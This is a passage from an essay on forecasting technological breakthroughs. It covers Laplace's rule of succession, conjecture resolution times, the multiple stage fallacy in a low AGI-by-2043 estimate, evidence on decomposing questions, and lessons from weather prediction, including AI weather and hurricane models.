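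A forecaster whose expected date will probably move back can still expect no revision on average, because the breakthrough might come early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which makes the average wait ten years. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without success and her expected date moves back by one year, and a 10% chance that the breakthrough comes that year, nine years sooner than she expected. These two possible revisions cancel out on average. People joke about the technologies that haven't arrived yet, so they mostly notice the delays.

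A long wait should make a forecaster doubt the hazard rate she assumed. If a problem had a median wait of 6.5 years, it would have only about one chance in a thousand of staying open for 65 years. If it does stay open that long, it is much more likely that the problem was harder than she thought.

The rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, allows for this. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the rule follows from assuming that the trials are independent with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before the first trial.

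For a breakthrough, each year can count as a trial. If p is the unknown chance of success in a year, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over every value of p from 0 to 1 gives 1 ÷ (n + 1). The chance of n + m failures is likewise 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after n failures, at least m more will follow:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

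This probability equals one half when m = n + 1, so the median further wait is one year more than the time already spent. After 50 years without success, that wait is 51 years, and the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 52. Each further year without success moves the forecast date two years later, because a year has passed and the problem now looks hard enough to add another year to the wait. Turchi recalled a similar pattern in fusion, where the expected wait kept pace with the age of the research programmes.

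Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years of history, which gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The rule is for people who know only the record of successes and failures. Laplace added that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will, but critics have called his figure absurd.

Laplace's rule of succession is more sensible for old problems than for new ones. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that critics have accused the rule of giving new events both too much probability and too little. If each year counts as a trial, a project that nobody has yet begun gets a 50% chance of success in its first year, but if each month counts as a trial, it gets a 92% chance in the same year. After 50 years of failure, the choice of months or years hardly changes the estimate.

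Adding some imaginary years of failure at the start can improve the rule. A forecaster who begins with a median wait of 20 years adds 20 imaginary years, so after n real years without success, her median further wait is n + 20 years. After 30 years, it is another 50. Her original estimate still affects the forecast, but less as the years pass.

The related Lindy's law makes the average remaining life of something proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which studies how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that this implies a power law. For an unsolved problem, Lindy's law gives different dates from Laplace's rule. If the average further wait equals the time already spent, the median further wait after 50 years is about 21 years. If the median equals the time already spent, as in Laplace's rule, the average is infinite. A forecaster who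 says that fusion needs "about as long again" could mean the average or the median.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a similar rule, which sets the hazard rate at one divided by the current age. It argues that forecasters should also use what they know about the time scales involved. A new play, for example, has to survive its first reviews, and then lasts only as long as its producer will pay for it. Research has such time scales too. If ITER starts its deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039 as planned, a breakthrough that depends on their results cannot come before then, even if a rule based only on the age of fusion research gives it some chance of doing so.

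### How hard it is to date even one breakthrough

Mathematics has unusually good records of single breakthroughs, because historians often know when a conjecture was stated and when it was settled. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) collected 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012. The data roughly fitted a constant 1% chance each year that an open conjecture would be settled, or an average wait of 100 years.

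Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a similar study for AI Impacts, includes conjectures that are still open by counting the years each has lasted so far. A constant rate again fitted closely, but the median wait was 117 years, which implies an average of about 169. The two studies' estimated waits differed by a factor of 1.7, even though both drew on the same encyclopedia.

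Both results are rough. People remember the conjectures that stayed open for decades and forget those proved within a few months. The number of mathematicians has also grown, which may have hidden a tendency for older, harder problems to be solved more slowly. Hisano and Sornette found that several other curves fitted about as well, and concluded that the data could not support a firm answer.

They nevertheless estimated a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024, and nobody did. They write that they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance each year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years. If the yearly chance is constant, the past 41 years don't affect later ones, so the chance of a solution in the remaining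 12 was only about 11%.

Experts also find it hard to say which of several problems will be solved first. Erdős and Graham write in *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory* that the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three problems in a lecture in the early 1920s. He said "something like this": probably everyone present would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A number is transcendental if it is not a solution of any nonzero polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

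The proofs came in the reverse order. The Russian mathematician Rodion Kuzmin proved the result about 2^√2 in 1930, building on work by Carl Siegel, who had been in Hilbert's audience. In 1934, while Hilbert was still alive, Alexander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved a much more general result (Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2026, *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem*). Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was not proved until November 2026, when anyone who had heard the lecture at 20 would have been well over 120.

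The story is second-hand, and people retell it because Hilbert was wrong. Someone ranking three problems at random would also get the order exactly backwards one time in six. Even knowing the correct hazard rates would not have made the order certain. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis had twice the hazard rate of Fermat's theorem and four times that of the 2^√2 problem. It would be solved first with probability 4/7, and Fermat's theorem would then come second with probability 2/3, so Hilbert's order would be right only 38% of the time. But the exact reverse would happen about 5% of the time, so he probably did misjudge how hard the problems were.

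A milestone is easier to date when there is a measured trend leading up to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a 1989 survey of 43 people at the World Computer Chess Championship about when a program would beat the human champion. Only one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named earlier years, and 29 named later ones or said never. But chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and forecasters who extrapolated that trend got almost exactly the right date.

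The Riemann hypothesis had no such trend. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October, about five weeks before the proof, Tao suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. OpenAI had announced the weaker quasi-Riemann result ten days before he said this. The typical forecast on the website Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just before the proof was announced. Mowshowitz points out that many users rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

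A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. A July 2026 post by a writer called Myk gave the date as 21 November, one day after the actual announcement. But the same post also predicted that Gödel's theorem would be refuted the following February, and when enough people guess, somebody will usually get close to the right date.

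The problem's age did not suggest that a proof was near. After 167 years without one, Laplace's rule gives a 0.6% chance of a proof in the next year, or about 0.06% in the next 40 days. Claude gave almost the same estimate, 0.05%, when someone asked about a 40-day window. But for most of that time, people had worked on the problem without capable AI. At the 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette estimated, their 84 open conjectures would have produced less than one solution a year on average, while the Hindustan Times reports that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November 2026. These were different lists of problems, but a forecaster who had seen the first of those solutions had good reason to stop relying on the old rate.

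## Whether listing the steps makes a forecast better

The engineer with five unsolved problems made a conjunctive forecast by listing the steps her project needed and multiplying their conditional probabilities. In 2023 two forecasters used the same method to argue that AI was very unlikely to take over nearly all human work within twenty years. Critics replied that the method can make almost anything look unlikely.

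### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated 0.4% in their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

Their definition was demanding. The contest described AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that was already doing such work on a large scale by 1 January 2043. It had to cost no more than $25 an hour, including a share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needed one. They called this transformative AGI. A human-level AI that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost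 too much to run. In later online comments, Sanders called AGI of some kind by 2043 much, much more likely than transformative AGI.

The table lists their ten steps. Each chance assumes that the steps above it have succeeded, and the third column shows the product of the chances up to that step.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Product so far | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
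| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation does not delay it past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
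| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

Someone who disagrees with one or two of these numbers will still get a low answer. If the first two steps, which concern software, were certain, the result would rise only to about 1.7%. Making the cost step certain as well would raise it to about 10%. That 10% is the product of the other seven steps, which give a 28% chance of getting both the robots and the chips and a 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay.

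The cost step matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. Renting enough chips to match that in 2023 would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. To leave room for training and robots within the $25-an-hour limit, that cost had to fall about a hundred-thousandfold. They expected better hardware to provide a hundredfold at most, so the AI would also have to manage with roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation, which they thought possible but unlikely.

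The forecast also depends on the deadline. The same list gave a 41% chance of success by 2100, partly because the authors thought 77 years was enough time to train AI at human speed and build any number of factories. Sanders later guessed 3% for 2053, without giving it much thought. If that guess is right, success by 2053 is about seven times as likely as success by 2043.

### Which steps the evidence has moved

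Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but the estimates for some of its steps already look outdated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave algorithms 60%, partly because AI had not mastered walking, driving, reading medical scans, or simulating a worm with 302 nerve cells, which they took as a sign that something fundamental was missing. Since then, AI has reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and driverless taxis have spread to several cities, though they still need remote help. These results don't cover every kind of work, but 60% now looks too low.

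The evidence on learning speed is more mixed. People learn most jobs by trial and error, and the essay pointed out that an AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. This limit hardly applies to mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts, but it may still apply to running a shop. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

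The cost estimate depends heavily on treating the brain as a guide to how much computation AI will need. In 2023 a critic objected that AI could already match people on many visual tasks with far less computation than this approach implied. The newer results in mathematics and programming seem to support this objection. But a machine that can do an expert's work might still use so much computing time that it costs more than the expert.

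METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research could affect several steps at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had thought such a feedback loop unlikely to cause a sudden acceleration, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips had all been used to produce more of themselves without causing one. They also advised anyone who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the chances of delay, since there would be less time for a war or depression to interfere. A reader who becomes more optimistic about the software should therefore revise the other estimates too.

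Suppose that reader raises the two software steps to 95% and 80%, the cost step to 60%, robots and chips to 70% each, and the combined chance of avoiding delays from 38% to 70%. Her product is about 16%, some forty times the original, even though she treats no step as certain. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the forecast can change when one piece of evidence affects the estimates for most of the steps.

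### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. The stages were the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first state contests, the winnowing of the field, the collection of delegates and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's team had compared Trump with earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann.

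Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy". He mainly objected that forecasters don't properly imagine the earlier stages succeeding. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four of Silver's stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's original estimates implied 25% from that point. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a success is less persuasive than seeing it happen.

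Yudkowsky also argued that people prefer moderate probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage cannot give a six-stage outcome more than 26%, however likely it is. A sceptic can lower the answer further by adding stages. Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the same result, although he did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. He advised people to avoid the method altogether.

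The last two stages explain only part of Silver's miss. If he had kept 50% for each of the first four stages but used the markets' 75% for the last two together, his forecast would have risen from 1.6% to 4.7%. In an article quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". A forecast in that range requires about 70% per stage, so he must have been too pessimistic about the early stages as well.

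Silver also admitted that he had not built a real statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed, and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump. A forecaster who ignores good polls can be wrong even without multiplying probabilities. One nomination is also weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

### The rule is valid, but the numbers may not be

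The multiplication rule is a theorem, not a fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives exactly the right answer if every step is necessary, the steps together are enough, and each probability is correct given that the earlier steps succeeded. Defenders of the method say that Yudkowsky's complaints are about careless use of it.

One of them is Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whose forecast about cryonics Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will one day revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote explained. He had looked for other routes and found none likely enough to matter. He had also decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, so he was not looking for reasons to say no.

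But Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine vividly enough that the earlier steps have succeeded. His first version also included so many miscellaneous ways to fail that their combined probability was 75%, which he later thought too high. Yudkowsky's warning about long lists therefore applied to Kaufman's first attempt, even though Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work.

Kaufman's best example of the method working comes from online business. To predict how many people will buy something after seeing an advertisement, a company estimates what share will click on it, what share of those will open an account, and what share of those will pay. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But the company can measure each share among people who have already completed the previous step, so each estimate is already conditional on the earlier steps. Forecasters of transformative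 AGI have no comparable record of past attempts to measure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed Silver's mistake and argued that they had avoided it, because assuming that earlier steps had succeeded changed several of their numbers considerably. They expected chip factories and power stations to multiply much faster in a world that had already invented AGI. They also expected more regulation and a greater risk of war in that world, so assuming success made some later steps less likely. Proper conditioning therefore need not raise the answer, although Yudkowsky's examples can give the impression that it always does.

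If the authors adjusted their figures enough, the result is 0.4%. If the figures were closer to unconditional chances, the same ten numbers would be consistent with any answer from 0% to 16%, the chance of the least likely step. Readers can't check how fully the authors imagined each success.

They also offered their 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method was not rigged to produce low numbers. That figure shows the method can produce a high number, but because they chose all the inputs for both dates, it is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

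Another objection is that the steps can compensate for one another. Suppose a student takes five tests and needs an above-average total. If the scores are independent, her chance of scoring above average on every test is 1 in 32, but her chance of an above-average total is about one half, because a good score can make up for a bad one. Similarly, very efficient AI could run on fewer chips, and very clever AI could work with clumsier robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this within the cost step, where they combined estimates of hardware and software, and they said that conditional probabilities accounted for the rest. Conditional probabilities can do this in principle, but only if the forecaster thinks through how each earlier success might have happened.

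The list also includes five outside events that could delay AI and none that could speed it up. A war might destroy chip factories, but it might also make governments spend heavily on AI, as the Second World War did with the atomic bomb. A forecaster could account for possible accelerations in the estimates for the other steps, but one who lists only possible delays is likely to give them too much weight.

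A forecast as low as 0.4% also leaves little room for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given even a 10% chance that the contest judges understood the question better than they did, the judges' range of 10% to 45% would by itself have contributed between 1% and 4.5%, which is already more than 0.4%.

They replied that 0.4% is less extreme than it sounds. They listed 20 ways for the world to miss transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways to reach it, so giving all 22 equal probability would produce a starting estimate of 9%. They admitted that someone who listed two failures and 20 successes could just as well start at 91%. That seems a better reason to distrust counting scenarios than to accept a low forecast.

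### Adding up the ways to succeed

The opposite error to the multiple stage fallacy is to list so many routes to a goal that success looks certain. If an enthusiast names twelve ways to build a fusion power station and gives each a 15% chance, adding the chances gives 180%, which is impossible. Addition works only when no two routes can both succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

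That estimate can still be far too high, because few people can tell a 15% chance from a 5% one. At 5% each, the twelve routes would give 46%. The chance would be lower still if all twelve needed the same uninvented wall material. People may hesitate to say 1% about a route that someone has carefully described, just as they hesitate to say 98% about a step.

People seldom write this sum out. They are more likely to say there are many ways something could happen and leave the listener to conclude that it probably will. This makes the error harder to catch than it would be in a table of ten percentages.

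### What the experiments found

Bar-Hillel's marble experiment gives one reason to expect listing the steps to help, since people overestimated the chance of a long chain of likely draws when they judged it as a whole. But she told them the chance of each draw. Other researchers have tested people who have to estimate the parts themselves.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half answered directly. The others estimated parts of the problem, such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much they smoked, and the researchers combined these estimates into an answer. Estimating the parts gave significantly better results in nine of 13 comparisons and worse results in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of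 the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts.

Two decades later, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that the benefit depended on the question. The study collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people. The table shows four of its ten questions and the typical factor by which people were wrong.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Built from parts |
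|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question helped on five of the six very large quantities, which people found hard to picture, but hurt on three of the four smaller ones. On the number of Argentine immigrants, people disagreed as much about each part as about the final answer, so multiplying the parts only combined their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on large quantities as about twentyfold, but they reached that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the factors gives a typical gain of about fourfold.

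Splitting questions into parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who worked from parts expected 33%, and 9% were. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* found similar overconfidence when programming students estimated how long their projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% tails of the students' estimates, and splitting the projects into subtasks did not help.

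All of these experiments were about quantities, whereas a conjunctive forecast multiplies the chances of events that either happen or do not. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds hardly any evidence on whether that improves accuracy. It quotes a 2006 review that found researchers had seldom compared forecasts built from parts with forecasts made as a whole. According to the review, splitting a question can also make a forecast worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people out.

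The same post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, some split into steps and some not, in under six hours. This would be a useful start, but it would be too small to settle the argument about very low probabilities. Among 35 events, about 0.7 would happen on average if the true chance of each were 2%, and about 3.5 if it were 10%. Luck could easily hide a difference that small.

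Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can mislead even when there is plenty of data. In drug development, multiplying the rates for each trial phase gave only half the approval rate that Wong and colleagues found by tracing whole programmes. A forecaster who guesses ten rates for a technology that does not yet exist could be wrong by much more.

### When a list of steps helps

Listing the steps is most likely to help when the forecaster knows more about the parts than about the whole. Engineers may have good evidence about how long a magnet takes to build but almost none about when fusion will reach the grid. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking several people separately and splitting the question only if they agree more about the parts than about the whole, a test that would also suit technology forecasts.

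Every step also has to be necessary. A power station that burns deuterium and tritium needs a supply of tritium, whatever its design, so the tritium supply belongs on the list. A particular kind of magnet belongs there only if the forecast is about one company's machine. Where there are several ways to complete a step, the forecaster should estimate the chance that at least one of them works. She should also be willing to give a step a probability of 97% where the evidence supports it, and to revise her estimates for the later steps whenever an earlier one succeeds.

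A list of steps can be useful even when the product of its probabilities is unreliable, because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks 0.4% is absurd can see from the table that the 16% for cost lowers the result far more than the 95% for avoiding a depression. Two forecasters can then argue about how much computation AI needs, a question researchers can study.

It also helps to write down a direct estimate before multiplying. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected an answer below 10%, and were surprised to get a small fraction of 1%. They kept the product partly because they believed they had been generous to AI at each step. The gap could mean that their first estimate had left out several real obstacles, or that multiplying ten cautious guesses had produced one very confident forecast. They could not determine which from the multiplication alone.

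## The comparison with weather prediction

Weather forecasts have improved steadily for decades. Like technology forecasters, weather forecasters work out the future step by step, but they start with measurements, use known laws of physics, and learn within days whether they were right. Technology forecasters would find some of these advantages hard to get.

### How a weather forecast is made

At the start of the twentieth century, the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) calls this audacious, because there were few regular observations of the atmosphere, no computers, and little understanding of whether weather was predictable. Lewis Fry Richardson later tried the calculation by hand, with little success.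 In 1950 a team in Princeton used an electronic computer to recalculate weather that had already happened, and in 1954 forecasters in Stockholm made the first computer forecasts of future weather. Calculating the weather had itself required several breakthroughs, and anyone in 1904 predicting when it would succeed would have had to foresee the computer.

A modern forecast starts with an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations supply measurements, but these leave gaps. A computer therefore combines them with a forecast made a few hours earlier, giving more weight to whichever usually has smaller errors.

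The computer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies equations for the movement of air, the conservation of mass and heat, and the behaviour of gases. These give the wind, pressure and temperature at every grid point a few minutes later. The computer repeats the step until it reaches the forecast day. By 2015 the leading centres were solving the equations at about half a billion points per step. The computer still has to use approximate formulas for anything smaller than the distance between grid points, such as a single cloud.

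Since the starting estimate is never exactly right, forecasters run the calculation many times from slightly different starting points that are all consistent with the measurements. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If it rains in Paris on Friday in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is roughly 70%. Forecasters can then check whether such numbers are calibrated by counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 70% chance.

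### Lorenz's limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they go because two almost identical starting points lead to increasingly different weather. Lorenz (1975) reported that small errors in large computer models of the atmosphere generally doubled every two to four days. The growth slows as the errors get larger, and eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random.

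Suppose forecasters get today's temperatures wrong by an average of 0.25°C, and the error doubles every two days. It reaches 0.5°C on day 2, 1°C on day 4, 2°C on day 6, 4°C on day 8 and 8°C on day 10. If a random guess would also be wrong by about 8°C, the forecast is useless by day 10.

If errors of every size doubled at this rate, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by two days. Forecasting a month ahead would require measurements about a thousand times more accurate, which would be extremely hard but possible in principle.

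Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, his 1963 equations could not show whether this was true, because they did not describe how air movements of different sizes affect one another, but his 1969 paper did. Better measurements leave only smaller features unobserved, such as individual gusts, and errors in those grow faster. In the example, the first halving of the error might add two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on. These gains never add up to more than four days, however many times forecasters halve the error, so no forecast could be useful beyond day 14.

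Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual forecast limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Newer physics-based simulations suggest a limit of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

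The limit also depends on what people want to predict. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large weather patterns, and about a season for shifts in the global circulation.

### AI hindcasts beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast uses the recent state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, and feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast. Its developers trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015, and it contains no equations of physics.

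The researchers made two forecasts for every day of 2020, then looked for starting conditions that would have made them more accurate. They compared each forecast with what had actually happened, calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in the starting estimate, yet they cut the error ten days ahead by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which the researchers adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

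But nobody could have found these starting conditions without already knowing the weather that followed. Some of the improvement came from cancelling GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

AI models may also be unsuited to finding the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models fail to reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, fast movements of air. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version with one-hour steps came closer to the error growth in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

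Vonich and Hakim point out that their hindcasts matched the real atmosphere, not a simulated one, so they think large weather patterns must be predictable for at least that long. This is some evidence against a hard two-week limit, but it gives little reason to expect month-long daily forecasts soon, because forecasters would have to pick the right starting conditions out of a huge number that fit today's measurements about equally well.

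### A day per decade, then a day at once

Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They credit a steady accumulation of scientific and technological advances, with few dramatic breakthroughs. Solar power also improved through many separate advances.

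In hurricane forecasting, AI has recently produced about a decade's worth of progress in one step. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's model WeatherNext Cyclones in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. They trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only about 10 megabytes of records of nearly 5,000 storms. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On average, the AI model gives a day or more of extra warning at the same accuracy.

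Its ensembles are fairly well calibrated. The runs in a good ensemble should differ from one another by about as much as their average differs from the real storm. Alet and colleagues found that their ensembles came close to this for storm tracks but varied slightly too little in wind speed. The model can also produce 1,000 runs in minutes, while forecasters traditionally use about 50. This helps with rare events, since an outcome with a 1 in 200 chance would appear in about five of 1,000 runs but usually in none of 50.

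Outside researchers have found similar strengths and one persistent weakness. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a related DeepMind model, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the European ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

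Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts for the second season running. The center's specialists still decide how to combine the models. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, says individual models can "wildly flip" from one forecast to the next (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

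### What technology forecasters have to do without

Weather forecasters have equations for how the atmosphere changes, but nobody has such equations for how one discovery leads to the next. Physicists can calculate how hot a fusion plasma must be, but they can't predict when somebody will find a wall material that can withstand the neutrons for long enough.

Weather forecasters can also measure the current state of the atmosphere. Technology forecasters can sometimes measure part of their starting position, such as how long a plasma holds its heat, but they cannot measure how long it will take someone to have an idea that nobody has had yet.

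When the date is too far ahead for weather forecasts to be useful, forecasters can still use the average for the time of year, which they know from decades of records, so their errors stop growing. Technologies that need several breakthroughs seldom have a base rate nearly as good. A forecast of when such a technology will arrive can also be wrong by any number of years, because a breakthrough may never come.

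Another advantage of weather prediction is fast scoring, which Bauer and colleagues think sets it apart from many other sciences. A centre that issues a forecast twice a day gets about 730 results a year for each place and forecast range. If it gives a 70% chance of rain on 400 occasions, and the forecasts are well calibrated and the outcomes independent, it will usually rain on between 65% and 75% of them. A technology forecaster might give only ten events a 70% chance. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, there is about a one in seven chance that five or fewer will happen, and she may wait thirty years for the results.

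Quick results also help forecasters work out what went wrong. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe was badly wrong. Researchers traced the error to part of the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while keeping conditions in that area close to what had actually happened, about half the error disappeared. Nobody can rerun the nuclear aircraft programme with better management to see how much of the delay came from the materials.

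Technology forecasters could get some of this feedback by predicting intermediate results, such as whether a magnet will pass its next test. That would show whether they understand magnets, but much less about whether they can predict the discovery the project still needs.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People who read a technology forecast can change what happens, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Technology forecasts are therefore more like forecasts of deaths from a hurricane than forecasts of the hurricane itself. A hurricane warning can prompt people in the storm's path to leave, so a forecast of many deaths may turn out wrong because people acted on it.

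Funding is the most direct way for this to happen. At its present budget, the engineer's project with five unsolved problems has a 33% chance of finishing within 15 years. If a review panel wrongly reported a 5% chance, and the sponsor responded by cutting enough staff to halve every hazard rate, the chance would fall to about 5%. If the panel instead reported 82%, and the sponsor hired enough people to double every hazard rate, the chance would rise to about 82%. The sponsor's response would make either forecast correct, even if the panel had made up the number.

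The Moon landing came about six years before the president's science advisers expected it, because Kennedy paid for a faster programme than they had assumed. If he had accepted their date as a reason not to hurry, the forecast might have been much more accurate. Extra funding does not reliably speed up research, however, as the search for an HIV vaccine shows.

Making a forecast can also cause it to fail. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy helped prompt Szilard to think of the chain reaction. If Herbert York was right, optimistic predictions of when the nuclear aircraft would be ready also delayed it.

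A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by giving a separate date for each level of funding, as the American fusion planners did in 1976. Readers can then see how much of the forecast depends on their own funding decision. However, nobody can test the dates for funding levels that are never provided. Forecasters who depend on the money also have a reason to choose an attractive date, since it may help them get funded, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather.

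### Storms stronger than any in the training data

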